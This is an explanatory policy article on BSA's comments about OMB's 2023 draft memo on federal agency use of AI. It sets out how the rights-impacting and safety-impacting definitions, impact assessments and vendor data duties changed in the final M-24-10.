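# BSA's comments on the White House budget office's 2023 draft memo on federal agency use of AI

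## The draft memo and BSA's response

On 5 December 2023, BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for business software companies, filed comments on a draft memorandum about federal agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI). The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had published the draft on 1 November, and comments were due the day BSA filed. The draft covered who in each agency would be responsible for its use of AI, which uses needed special safeguards, and what those safeguards were. OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 and replaced it in April 2025.

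OMB's memoranda bind federal agencies and affect companies only through what agencies buy and on what terms. One commenter doubted that OMB could make an agency stop using AI that failed the memo's requirements. OMB's published reply to the public, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, in which Congress told OMB to issue a memorandum to agency heads on their use of AI. It also cited the later Advancing American AI Act and OMB's long-standing authority over federal information technology. The memo was overdue. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired a hearing on the subject on 6 December, said the law had required it more than two years earlier, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Policy on AI* (2024).

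Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the timetable. A later order revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The order assigned tasks to more than 40 federal bodies. Section 10.1(b) gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI (Federal Register, 2023). It also prescribed much of the guidance's content, including a Chief AI Officer in every agency, required risk-management practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and a list of uses that agencies must presume to have such effects. Biden also asked for recommendations on applying those practices to AI that agencies buy. Commenters could therefore argue about the wording and reach of the safeguards, but they had little room to dispute whether there would be any.

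### What the draft asked of agencies

OMB's draft memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, is 26 pages long. It covers new and existing AI that agencies develop, buy or use, but excludes AI that is part of a national security system. It has three parts after the preliminaries.

The draft's governance section would give each agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who would coordinate its AI work, promote useful applications and manage the risks. The largest agencies would also need an AI Governance Board, chaired by the deputy secretary and meeting at least quarterly. Every agency would publish a plan for complying with the memo, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Most would also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Agencies had reported over 700 such uses in 2023, according to the White House's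 *OMB Releases Implementation Guidance Following President Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

The innovation section was less strict. The largest agencies would have a year to publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible AI use, and most of the rest of the section was advice on computing infrastructure, data, security approvals, hiring and generative AI.

OMB put the draft's toughest requirements in the section on risk. Agencies outside the intelligence community would have to review each use of AI and decide whether it was "rights-impacting" (bearing on matters such as civil liberties, equal opportunity or access to services) or "safety-impacting" (bearing on matters such as human life, the environment or critical infrastructure). If it was either, the agency would have to apply a set of minimum practices by 1 August 2024 or stop using the system until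 those practices were in place.

| | Both categories | Rights-impacting AI, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Complete an AI impact assessment; test the system in a real-world context; have reviewers who did not help develop it evaluate it | Check for discrimination and for uneven performance across demographic groups, and use representative data; consult affected groups |
| During use | Monitor the system, with a human review at least once a year; mitigate new risks; train operators; keep human judgment in high-risk decisions; give public notice through the inventory | Monitor for discrimination; notify people whom an AI-influenced decision harms; offer human consideration and a remedy; offer an opt-out where practicable |

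Of the items on this list, the impact assessment affects a supplier's business the most. It records the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality.

An agency that could not meet the August date for a particular use could ask OMB for a limited extension. Its Chief AI Officer could also waive a practice in writing, after a risk assessment, on the ground that following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The practices did not apply to research and development, or to testing a vendor's product solely to decide whether to buy it.

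### The NIST framework

Some of these practices come from the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and standards. Congress had ordered NIST to write it as a voluntary resource for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (Goodloe, 2023) lists its four core functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Roughly, an organization settles who is responsible for AI risk, works out where a system will operate and whom it could affect, tests for the problems it has identified, and then decides what to do about them.

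Biden's order told OMB to derive the minimum practices, where appropriate, from this framework and from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House statement of principles. OMB did so by writing its own list. The draft mentions the framework mainly as a source of further good practices that agencies were "encouraged" to adopt.

Kate Goodloe, a managing director of BSA, told Mace's subcommittee on 6 December that this was too little. She asked OMB to anchor the required practices in the framework itself, so that agencies could assess their work in a common language. Her request had a precedent in NIST's cybersecurity framework, which federal agencies have had to use since 2017 and which private companies also use widely. Representative Gerald Connolly, playing devil's advocate, asked why NIST should have this role and not OMB or the General Services Administration, the government's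 central purchasing agency. Goodloe answered that NIST had the expertise and had already succeeded with frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability transcript.

OMB left the relationship as it was. A "few commenters" wanted the memo to incorporate the NIST framework or the OECD's AI principles, and OMB replied that the text already encouraged agencies to supplement its baseline with practices from NIST and other reputable bodies.

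### Why BSA's members cared

BSA had 40 member companies at the time, including Adobe, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce, SAP and Workday. They sell mostly to other organizations, and agencies across the federal government use their products. The government bought more than $100 billion of IT products and services in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

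The draft put its duties on the agency, but an agency that has bought a system often cannot carry them out alone because it may not know what data went into the product or how the maker tested it. OMB anticipated this and suggested that Chief AI Officers might send vendors "voluntary requests" for updated documentation or testing in the months before the August deadline. An interagency council would also recommend which documents a federal AI contract should require. Although the requests were described as voluntary, a vendor's refusal could leave the agency unable to go on using the product.

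Goodloe also counted six regulatory efforts then under way on how companies sell IT to the government, including the AI guidance, new cybersecurity clauses in procurement rules and a revision of FedRAMP, the program through which the government approves cloud services. She argued that a single change in contracting rules can force a supplier to revisit both its contract terms and how it provides and maintains the product. With six efforts under way, a company might rework a product for one rule and then find that another had changed. She proposed that OMB coordinate the efforts, since it was involved in several of them.

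BSA did support some AI regulation. In the same testimony, Goodloe urged Congress to legislate guardrails for private companies that develop or use high-risk AI, which would have applied directly to BSA's own members.

### Five weeks for comments

Asking the public about a draft OMB memo is not the usual practice. Ross Nodurft, a former OMB official who led the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a coalition of technology companies selling to government, told the subcommittee as much and welcomed the step. The formal notice, OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), appeared on 3 November with eight questions:

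1. Were the requirements for Chief AI Officers flexible enough for agencies of very different sizes?
2. What coordinating bodies should agencies copy, and should they create new ones or extend old ones?
3. How could OMB best advance responsible innovation?
4. How should agencies use generative AI, given adequate safeguards?
5. Which uses should OMB add to, remove from or revise in the lists of presumed rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI?
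6. Did the minimum practices set a suitable baseline for all agencies and all such uses?
7. What materials would help agencies write the memo's requirements into contracts?
8. What should agencies make public in their inventories?

Commenters could also raise other points. The fifth, sixth and seventh questions mattered most to software suppliers because the answers would determine which products were subject to the safeguards and what paperwork that involved.

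BSA's first recorded response was a joint letter dated 14 November, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) published. In it, BSA and nine other groups asked OMB Director Shalanda Young for at least 60 more days to comment. The co-signers included the Chamber, TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association and Nodurft's alliance, along with groups for insurers and defense contractors. They argued that the draft raised overlapping issues that they could not assess separately. They also noted that comments on the FedRAMP revision were due on 27 November and comments on a supply-chain security rule on 4 December, around a holiday, and that officials had already extended the comment deadlines for two other procurement rules to February.

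OMB refused to extend the comment period. It explained in a footnote to the March 2024 response that the period had been sufficient, citing the number, variety and detail of the comments, including those from groups that had asked for an extension. This is not a strong argument, because a group that misses the deadline loses its say, so filing on time is little evidence that it had enough time. Nodurft complained at the hearing that the rush would deprive OMB of much of what industry could have told it. But OMB had to finish the memo by 28 March, when Biden's 150 days ran out. Sixty more days would have extended the comment period to 3 February 2024 and left less than eight weeks to read the submissions and rewrite the memo. This seems a better reason for refusing, though OMB did not give it.

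So the deadline of 5 December held. OMB counted 208 written submissions, a few of which it did not post publicly because of what they contained or because their senders withdrew them. (Plain-text copies of the response print the figure as "2082", because the mark for footnote 2 follows the number.)

### What BSA filed

Inside AI Policy, a trade publication, covered BSA's filing the day it was submitted. In *BSA Urges OMB to Lower AI Adoption Barriers*, Mitchell (2023) reported that BSA praised the executive order and proposed adjustments to bring the guidance into line with best practice in mitigating risk. In the passage he quoted, BSA called the draft's risk-management practices important and was "encouraged" that OMB wanted agencies to adopt strong ones and to "attempt to categorize risks associated with government use of AI", because this would help agencies concentrate on the uses most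 dangerous to the public. The word "attempt" may hint at a reservation about how well OMB had drawn the categories. Nextgov/FCW's *Experts warn that OMB’s AI guidance could slow federal adoption* (2023) did report such a reservation, listing BSA among the trade groups worried about unclear definitions of high-risk AI.

This account relies on press reports, OMB's documents and BSA's other statements, not on the full text of the filing. Goodloe's testimony is the most detailed of those statements and the closest in time to the filing. She gave the subcommittee five recommendations for improving the draft a day after BSA filed its comments. Her testimony and the filing very probably overlap, but the filing may have put some points differently or left them out.

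The filing's effect is even harder to trace because OMB's response to the comments named no commenters. OMB published the response on the same day as the final memo and organized it into 27 topics, from national security systems to the labeling of government content. The response explains what OMB changed, but it attributes arguments only to "some commenters", "many commenters" or, occasionally, "one commenter".

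It is hard to tell how much BSA influenced the change to the August deadline. Goodloe "strongly" recommended giving agencies more time to put the minimum practices in place. OMB then moved the deadline to 1 December 2024 because "many commenters" had found the original too aggressive. BSA got some of what it had asked for in testimony to Congress, but others had made the same complaint, and at least one BSA member, Workday, had sent OMB its own comments.

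## Which government uses of AI count as high risk

The minimum practices applied only to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, so much of the argument over the draft was about which uses belonged in those two categories.

### The draft's test

An agency would start from two general definitions. AI was rights-impacting if its output was "a basis" for something an agency decided or did, and if the result affected a person or a community in a "legal, material, or similarly significant" way. The effect had to be on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; equal opportunities in areas such as housing, credit and jobs; or access to critical resources and services, including health care and government benefits. OMB defined safety-impacting AI more loosely, as any AI with "the potential to meaningfully impact" the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets,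 whether or not anyone based a decision on its output.

OMB then gave two lists of 11 purposes each, one for safety and one for rights. If an agency used AI to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome of a listed activity, it had to presume that the AI belonged in that list's category. The safety list included dams, nuclear reactors, moving vehicles and access to government buildings. The rights list included police risk assessments, asylum decisions, hiring, tenant screening, child custody and decisions about "government benefits or services". A use on neither list could still match a general definition, and OMB encouraged agencies to add their own entries.

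The lists also had a teaching purpose. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that they gave officials across the government a common idea of which systems deserved caution. (Sorelle Friedler contributed to the memo while working in the Biden White House.)

Finally, an agency's Chief AI Officer could rebut the presumption. The officer would have to assess and document the risks of the particular system in its setting, conclude that the system did not meet the definition, and tell OMB within 30 days. A rebuttal went further than a waiver because it removed the system from the category and so exempted it from all the minimum practices.

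### Too vague, or too broad

BSA complained that definitions in this part of the draft were ambiguous. According to Nextgov/FCW, BSA also found the threshold for triggering the minimum practices unclear. The article does not include BSA's reasoning, but the draft's wording could prompt such a complaint. An output can be "a basis" for a decision while having very little influence on it, and OMB did not say how much influence was "meaningful". BSA may have had other phrases in mind.

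Other trade groups complained that the definitions were too broad, which is a separate problem from being unclear. The Information Technology Industry Council told OMB that it was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk", and the Software & Information Industry Association feared that low-risk activities would be included. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote that the definition of "rights-impacting" could capture uses that were not high-risk, and asked OMB to align the memo with the NIST framework. The Council was exaggerating. One entry in the Interior Department's AI inventory, which Friedler and Selbst cite, is a system for detecting invasive bullfrogs. Nobody's civil rights depend on it, although an official who read the draft very literally might have hesitated over the word "environment". An OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the draft limited the extra safeguards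 to uses posing "a meaningful risk" to rights and safety.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and five other academics and former officials made a fuller argument in a letter to OMB on the letterhead of Stanford RegLab (2023), the research group that Ho directs. They praised much of the draft but objected mainly that OMB had counted AI used anywhere in a benefits program as high risk, whatever it did there. Software that turned a paper form into text, searched a file for evidence or put claims in a sensible order would face the same procedures as software that decided the claim.

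BSA thought this would hold back the programs that most needed better technology. By its figures, human decisions on eligibility for food assistance contain errors 44% of the time, and the share of unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 97% before the pandemic to below 60% during it. An agency that keeps its old process while it completes the paperwork for a new one therefore leaves some people worse off.

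Their best-known example was the Postal Service, which uses AI to read zip codes on envelopes. Machines have read handwritten digits since the 1960s. The draft told agencies to offer people a way to opt out of rights-impacting AI. Nextgov/FCW quoted Ho as saying that if reading zip codes counted as rights-impacting, the Postal Service would have to hire thousands of employees "just to read digits".

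The letter itself called this an "extreme example", and it is weaker than it sounds, because OMB required an opt-out only "where practicable", and hiring thousands of people to read envelopes is not practicable. But if zip-code reading counted as rights-impacting, the Postal Service would still have had to complete an impact assessment, an independent evaluation and the other safeguards for a technique that is decades old. Ho's group also expected cautious officials to read the text strictly.

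### The case for keeping the lists

Civil-liberties groups worried about the opposite mistake, in which an agency decides that a harmful system does not affect anyone's rights. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) asked OMB to widen the definition of rights-impacting AI, or at least not to narrow it. It also defended the presumptions, which require an agency to first show that a listed use does not affect rights. The ACLU argued that they reduce the harm to individuals when an agency misapplies the definition. Such an error could otherwise leave people with no notice that software had affected their case and no person to appeal to.

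The ACLU also argued that crude software can do serious damage. Idaho used an automated system to set the Medicaid benefits of individuals, in some cases cutting them by more than 30% without explanation. After the ACLU's state affiliate sued, it learned that the system was a set of formulas in a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet. The national organization therefore wanted OMB to say outright that no system was too simple to count as AI, and OMB put almost exactly that sentence into the final memo. It is unusual to find a commenter's wording reproduced so closely. OMB nevertheless kept an exclusion for software that follows only rules written by people, which might well have let the Idaho spreadsheet out. (The memo would not have reached a state program anyway.)

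The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, praised both lists but called the Chief AI Officer's power of rebuttal a "potential loophole" for "vast swathes of AI". It wanted agencies to publish every such decision and let staff take disputed ones to the deputy secretary. It also advised OMB to ignore complaints that the requirements were burdensome. That advice is a poor answer to Ho's group, which argued that the burden would fall partly on people waiting for benefits.

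In *Response to OMB's Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum* (Friedler and Chen, 2023), the research institute Data & Society also applauded OMB for starting from the presumption that certain uses affect people's rights. Friedler had a part in the memo, so this praise was not independent.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital civil-liberties group, wanted to keep everything on the lists and add several uses, such as the surveillance of public-housing tenants. CDT (2023) also thought lists would not be enough, because "people fail to recognize high-risk AI uses". It cited a study in which computer scientists with graduate training looked for the risks in an AI system and misjudged who was in danger, what the harm was and what caused it. It also cited NASA's inspector general, who found that staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. CDT's proposed remedies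 included worked examples, an interagency working group and a contact at OMB for officials who were unsure.

CDT and BSA both doubted that an official could reliably tell from the draft which uses of AI counted as high risk, although their usual positions suggest less agreement. They would probably have disagreed about what the official should do when in doubt.

### What OMB changed

OMB acknowledged the complaint that its definitions could sweep in "innocuous use cases" and rewrote them. The wording changed as follows.

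| | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights: role of the AI's output | "a basis" for a decision or action | "a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Rights: who is affected | An individual or community | A "specific individual or entity" |
| Rights: kind of effect | "legal, material, or similarly significant" | The same, with "binding" added |
| Rights: access to services | "critical resources or services" | "critical government resources or services", or the ability to apply for them |
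| Safety | AI with the potential to "meaningfully impact" safety | AI whose output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, with the potential to "significantly impact" safety |
| Trigger for the presumption | "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome | "control or significantly influence" the outcome, in real-world conditions |
| List entry on benefits | "government benefits or services" | "critical government resources or services" |

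"Principal" is the most important of these words. The draft required agencies to ask whether the AI's output figured in a decision, while M-24-10 required them to ask whether the decision rested mainly on that output. OMB included this instruction in the body of the memo as well as in the definitions. The change partly gives Ho's group what it wanted, since a search tool that finds a document is seldom the main basis for a ruling. Replacing "meaningfully" with "significantly" had less effect because, although the new word suggests a higher bar, OMB defined neither term.

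The switch from communities to specific individuals narrowed the definition, which now fits the rights list poorly. The list still includes crime forecasting, and OMB added gunshot detection. Both can direct police to a neighborhood without singling anyone out. A Chief AI Officer could therefore argue that such a listed system does not meet the definition, which is close to the loophole the Center for American Progress had feared.

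The definitions shrank, but each list grew from 11 entries to 14. OMB put medical uses on the safety list as well as the rights list. It also added detecting weapons, deciding whether to summon first responders, identifying people by their biometrics in public places, and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. The draft listed translation only in immigration settings. The final version covers translation for legally binding communication with any agency, as well as live interpretation that feeds directly into a decision when no competent interpreter is present. OMB dropped responses to insider threats and workplace training in virtual reality, and narrowed some of the remaining entries. For dams and power grids, for instance, only "safety-critical functions" now counted.

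OMB said it chose among the proposed additions by considering whether a federal agency was likely to use AI that way, whether the use was concrete enough for safeguards to work, and whether the draft already covered it. These criteria help explain why it rejected a proposal to list all AI in health care. It added monitoring public-housing tenants, which CDT had requested, but not union organizing, which both CDT and the Center for American Progress had requested.

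OMB also tightened the rules for rebutting the presumption that a use of AI is high risk. Chief AI Officers now had to make these decisions personally, review them if circumstances changed significantly, and certify each year that they were still valid. Agencies had to publish a summary of each decision and its justification, as far as law and policy allowed. The Center for American Progress had wanted this disclosure, but OMB did not adopt the appeal to the deputy secretary that it had also wanted.

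Some commenters had proposed a different design, such as a complete list of high-risk uses, centered on consequential decisions, that would have let a supplier check whether its product counted as high risk. OMB replied that no list could be complete because the government has too many missions and the technology changes too fast, and that the same use can be risky in one agency and harmless in another. This is a good reason to keep a general definition, but such a definition leaves some uncertainty about which uses count. OMB did move the lists to an appendix, where it could update them more easily.

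Another proposal was to sort uses into tiers of high, limited and low risk, as the European Union's AI Act does. OMB rejected this, saying little more than that its own method was "more streamlined". That reply is thin, because tiers would have directly addressed the complaint by Ho's group that one set of procedures applied to tools of very different risk. OMB instead made the criteria for entering the categories stricter, and a system that met them still had to follow every practice for its category unless the agency's Chief AI Officer granted a waiver.

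### Two uses under both texts

Under the draft, the digits a zip-code reader reads are clearly "a basis" for an action, because they determine where an envelope is sent. Whether that significantly affects someone's access to a critical service is arguable, because most letters matter little but some contain a benefit check. The list entry on government services covers decisions about access, eligibility or revocation, and a sorting machine makes none of these. The better interpretation is that zip-code reading was never rights-impacting, but Stanford RegLab had grounds for saying that it "potentially" was.

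M-24-10 makes it much safer to conclude that the mail-sorting software falls outside the definition, because routing an envelope is hardly a decision about a specific person that significantly affects that person's rights or access to services. The Postal Service could keep its machines running without an impact assessment. The "principal basis" wording doesn't exclude the software, since the digits it reads are the principal basis for routing the letter, and nearly the only one.

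If the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to summarize the documents in a disability claim, and an examiner read the summary before ruling, the draft would almost certainly classify the summarizer as rights-impacting. The summary would be a basis for a ruling on government benefits, and leaving out a key medical record could easily change the result. OMB used a similar pair of cases to show that context matters, noting that assessing a text summarizer for news articles differs greatly from assessing one that reviews applications for veterans' benefits.

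Under M-24-10, whether the system counts as rights-impacting depends on how the examiner uses the summary. If she reads only the summary, it is the principal basis for her decision, and the minimum practices apply. If she reads the whole file and uses the summary to navigate it, it probably is not the principal basis. But it may still "significantly influence" the outcome, in which case the agency must presume that the system is rights-impacting until its Chief AI Officer finds otherwise. OMB set a lower threshold for the presumption than for the definition, and systems that assist human decision-makers are likely to meet only the lower one.

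OMB also did not say how an agency should measure reliance on AI. An examiner with a heavy caseload may check every page at first but eventually trust the AI's summary, a tendency the memo calls automation bias. The memo still counts AI that "merely informs" a decision as a source of risk it is meant to address, even though such AI no longer meets the definition of rights-impacting.

The final wording largely resolves the complaint that harmless tools would count as high risk, but it only partly resolves the complaint, which Nextgov/FCW attributed to BSA, that the threshold was unclear. If a company sold the same summarizer to two benefits offices, one could have to apply every safeguard and the other none, because their examiners read files differently.

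## Impact assessments and what vendors must supply

OMB's draft required an agency to complete an AI impact assessment before using any system it classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The assessment had three parts, covering benefits, risks and data. An agency could write the first two largely by itself but would often need the vendor's help with the third.

### What the assessment covered

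The agency would start by stating the AI's purpose and expected benefit. Where possible, OMB wanted figures for the benefit, such as how much the AI would lower costs, shorten waits or reduce risk to life, so that the agency could check after deployment whether the AI had been worth using. If figures were not feasible, the agency had to show qualitatively that AI was a good fit for the task. For systems that learn from labeled examples, OMB added in a footnote that whatever the system predicts should be reliably measurable and represent the result the agency wants.

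The agency would next assess the risks by identifying the people most affected, working out how the system could fail, and recording any safeguards it planned beyond the minimum practices. It would have to consider failures caused by users as well as by the software. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency should not use the AI.

The third part covered the data behind the system, including the data used to train and test it. At a minimum, the agency had to document:

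- where the data came from and how good it was for the purpose;
- why it was relevant to the task;
- whether it was broad enough for the situations the AI would meet;
- whether its source was reliable;
- how someone had measured and limited errors, including errors from training on data that another AI had generated.

An office that has bought a commercial product is unlikely to know most of this. Under the draft, an agency that could not get the data after "a reasonable effort" had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the company that supplied the AI or the data, enough to answer the same questions. OMB imposed no duty on the company and gave the agency no general exception if the company refused.

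The agency still needed information from the vendor after the sale, because it had to retest the system at least once a year and after any change significant enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Vendors of cloud software update their products often, and an agency could hardly meet this requirement unless the vendor told it what had changed.

### BSA's earlier position

BSA had recommended impact assessments long before OMB's draft. In June 2021 it published a framework for reducing bias in AI, built around assessments at each stage of a system's life. It later told a Senate committee that best-practice documents like this one were not enough and that Congress should legislate. In *Impact Assessments*, a two-page paper from August 2023, BSA supported a legal requirement to assess high-risk systems but saw no need to assess software that predicts which fonts a document uses.

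BSA's main condition was that the law treat developers, who make AI systems, differently from deployers, who use them. BSA's *AI Developers and Deployers*, from March 2023, gives the example of a bank that uses another company's tool to sort loan applications. The developer knows what data it used to train the tool, while the bank deals with the applicants and decides who gets a loan. BSA therefore wanted two assessments. The developer's would cover the system's intended purpose, its known limitations and risks, an overview of the training data, and a summary of the tests done before sale. The deployer's would cover its own purpose, notices to the people affected, its evaluation of the system, the risks, and monitoring after launch.

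OMB asked for a single assessment from the agency deploying the AI, so the agency had to answer questions that BSA would have asked the developer.

In its June 2023 *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, BSA accepted that developers should give customers who deploy their systems "the information reasonably necessary" for an assessment, such as the system's capabilities, known limitations and guidelines for use. Training data was not among these examples, although BSA thought developers should keep an overview of it in their own records. BSA also wanted companies to keep their assessments confidential, though regulators could request them in an investigation. It argued that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish what they found.

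These papers all predate OMB's draft and mostly concern rules for private companies. They show how BSA approached the subject, but BSA may have asked OMB for something different in its December filing.

### Training data or test results

OMB's response attributes the main objection to the data questions only to "a number of commenters". They wanted agencies to examine what a system produces rather than the data that went into it. They argued that exhaustive records of the origin and reliability of training data would be infeasible for models trained on hundreds of gigabytes, and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. They suggested that OMB either accept summaries showing that a system was robust and its data suited the purpose, or ask only about data the agency itself contributed, for example when it fine-tuned a vendor's model (trained it further) on its own material.

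The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which had signed the November letter with BSA, made a similar argument in its own filing, the *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023). It considered scrutiny of training data a poor use of resources in many cases and preferred testing in realistic conditions. If OMB insisted on documentation, SIIA wanted a vendor to be able to say, for instance, that it had trained a model on medical literature, without giving details of the articles.

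OMB kept the questions about vendors' data because, it said, flawed training data significantly affects how a system performs in use. It referred to research without citing any, but the point is sound. If the training data and the test cases both leave out the same group, good test results are no evidence that the tool works for that group. BSA itself had recommended in its June 2023 comments that companies compare the demographics of their training data with those of the population a system would serve.

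OMB also replied that the phrase "sufficient descriptive information" already covered the request for summaries. This was a limited concession, because the phrase was already in the draft the commenters had objected to. A summary still had to answer every question on the list. SIIA's example, "medical literature," would probably fall short because it leaves out how the vendor chose and prepared the material.

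Some commenters wanted agencies to publish the source code and training data of their AI systems, which would have worried vendors more. OMB rejected the proposal, saying that existing laws and policies already limited what agencies could publish and that a new rule could conflict with them.

Others wanted agencies to keep longer records, though not necessarily to publish them. Some asked agencies to document any licenses for the training material, and others wanted a record of how agencies had obtained, processed, stored and secured the data, so that auditors could check it. OMB added requirements on the data's origin and preparation but left records of procurement and security to existing rules.

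The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, drafted its own version of the data section. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) expanded the five items to 13, adding the system's inputs and logic, the results of validation studies, and any use of its outputs beyond the intended purpose. EPIC's version would also have required agencies to show that the data was necessary and proportionate to the task, while OMB asked only whether it was relevant.

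EPIC doubted that agencies had the bargaining power to get good terms from vendors. It had reviewed 621 government AI contracts and found that few required an audit of the AI and few gave agencies strong control over data. The contracts it described in detail came from states and the District of Columbia, and federal buyers may do better. Still, weak contract terms are a serious problem for a policy that depends on agencies getting information from companies. EPIC wanted OMB to give agencies sample contract language that would require vendors to report on their systems. Other commenters also asked for model clauses, some to protect trade secrets. OMB answered that the memo would not require particular contract terms and that OMB would deal with procurement separately.

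### One form for every agency

Many commenters proposed a "do once, use many" approach, in which a vendor would complete one form and every agency would accept it as evidence of compliance. In M-24-10, OMB partly met this request by committing to promote shared templates, best practices, and technical resources for testing through an interagency council. A shared template can spare a vendor from answering the same question in several formats, but each agency still decides whether the answer is good enough.

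Commenters also asked OMB to build the AI requirements into FedRAMP, which puts cloud services through a standard security assessment. Agencies use the results to check vendors' security claims. OMB refused because FedRAMP covers broadly applicable security controls, while the memo's practices depend on how a particular agency uses the AI.

This is a good reason to make each agency do its own testing and risk analysis, but it is less convincing for the data questions. A product's training data may suit one task and not another, but its origin is the same whichever agency buys the product, so one reviewer could have checked the origin for the whole government. OMB did not discuss dividing the assessment this way.

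### A later deadline

Commenters who found the August deadline too aggressive also noted that it took no account of OMB's separate action on AI procurement, which was due by September. Agencies would have had to settle what they needed from vendors before they knew the new purchasing guidance. (OMB's response describes September as 180 days after Biden signed the executive order. That would have been April. The September date is 180 days after OMB issued the memo.)

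Moving the deadline to 1 December 2024 gave agencies about eight months from the memo's publication instead of four, but OMB became stricter about extensions. The draft required an extension to have a "limited and defined duration" but set no maximum. M-24-10 limited extensions to one year, ruled out renewals, and required agencies to apply before 15 October 2024. A vendor that was slow to produce its documentation could therefore rely on only one extension.

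### What vendors gained and lost in the final text

The draft left open how an agency should test a product without access to its code, model or data. M-24-10 required agencies in that position to use other methods, and OMB suggested querying the system and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Vendors could therefore keep their code and models to themselves. The second method requires some trust, because the vendor runs the test on its own product. OMB advised agencies to ensure, as appropriate, that vendors were not training their systems on the test data.

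The data requirements became more demanding in some places and less in others. The draft would have required agencies to describe the data's "provenance and quality". M-24-10 required them to describe how the data had been collected and prepared, including the provenance of any data used to "train, fine-tune, or operate the AI". This wording ruled out the proposal to cover only the agency's own data. Agencies also had to document whether the data was representative and how they or the vendor had dealt with gaps in it.

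But OMB dropped the separate questions about whether the data's source was reliable and how errors were limited, including errors from AI-generated training data. The general question about quality may cover some of this. The omission is still strange, because OMB had just defended the data section by pointing to the effects of flawed data.

OMB also expanded its advice on buying AI. It had already recommended that agencies obtain "model, data, and system cards", short documents that describe a model, its data or the whole system. It now suggested that they also obtain details of a product's known limitations, its intended use and the origin of its data, and, where appropriate, require enough monitoring after awarding a contract. EPIC welcomed "additional AI procurement obligations" in *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), but these items were recommendations. An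 agency could sign a contract without them, although this would make the compulsory assessment harder to complete.

As SIIA had requested, OMB replaced "copyright" with "intellectual property" in the list of laws that purchased AI must comply with. The new term also covers patents and trade secrets.

### The NIST framework stayed optional

In M-24-10, as in the draft, OMB only encouraged agencies to add practices from the NIST AI RMF. A footnote in M-24-10 also cited NIST's classification of attacks on machine-learning systems, and the memo encouraged agencies to write relevant NIST standards into their generative AI contracts. Because none of this was compulsory, a vendor that had organized its documentation around the framework could not assume that the documentation would satisfy an agency's impact assessment.

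SIIA had wanted OMB to require a risk assessment following the framework when agencies decided which uses were rights-impacting. In its June 2023 comments, before the draft came out, BSA called the framework appropriate for improving accountability and noted that a comparison with BSA's own framework had shown "significant alignment". Both frameworks recommend that organizations consult a range of people, assign responsibilities, choose measures for evaluation, and plan for incidents.

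Making the NIST framework compulsory, though, would probably not have settled what a vendor must disclose. BSA complained that the core of the first draft gave little guidance to organizations using a vendor's AI, as federal agencies do, or to vendors with limited insight into how their customers use it. In comments on the second draft, BSA also asked NIST to develop its guidance on impact assessments further. NIST may have addressed some of these concerns in the final version. But because NIST wrote the framework for organizations of every kind, OMB would still have had to specify what federal agencies needed to record.

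### A hypothetical hiring tool

Suppose that in late 2024 an agency wanted to buy a tool that ranks job applicants by their résumés. OMB listed pre-employment screening as presumptively rights-impacting in both versions of the memo, so under M-24-10 the agency would have to complete an assessment along these lines unless its Chief AI Officer rebutted the presumption.

| | What the agency would record | What it would seek from the vendor |
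|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | The aim, such as filling posts faster, with a measure it could check later; why the tool was better suited than alternatives, such as more human reviewers | The tool's intended use and known limitations |
| Risks | The applicants most affected; possible failures, such as recruiters never opening low-ranked applications; extra safeguards | Failures found in the vendor's own tests; advice on safe use |
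| Data | How the training data was collected and prepared; where it came from; whom it represented; how anyone had dealt with gaps | The data itself, or a description detailed enough to answer these questions |
| Discrimination | Whether the data included race, age or other protected characteristics, or details that could stand in for them; any gaps in performance between groups | A list of the details the tool uses; access for testing, or results on the agency's test cases |

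The data description is the only item M-24-10 explicitly required the agency to obtain from the vendor, and only if the agency could not get the data. The other entries in the right-hand column are based on OMB's procurement advice or on what the agency would need in practice.

The data description could change the agency's decision. A tool trained to predict whom managers hired in the past might rank applicants by how closely they resemble earlier recruits. The agency presumably wants people who will do the job well, and past hiring decisions are an imperfect measure of that. Comparing the tool's rankings with those of the agency's own recruiters might not reveal this problem, because the recruiters could share those managers' habits.

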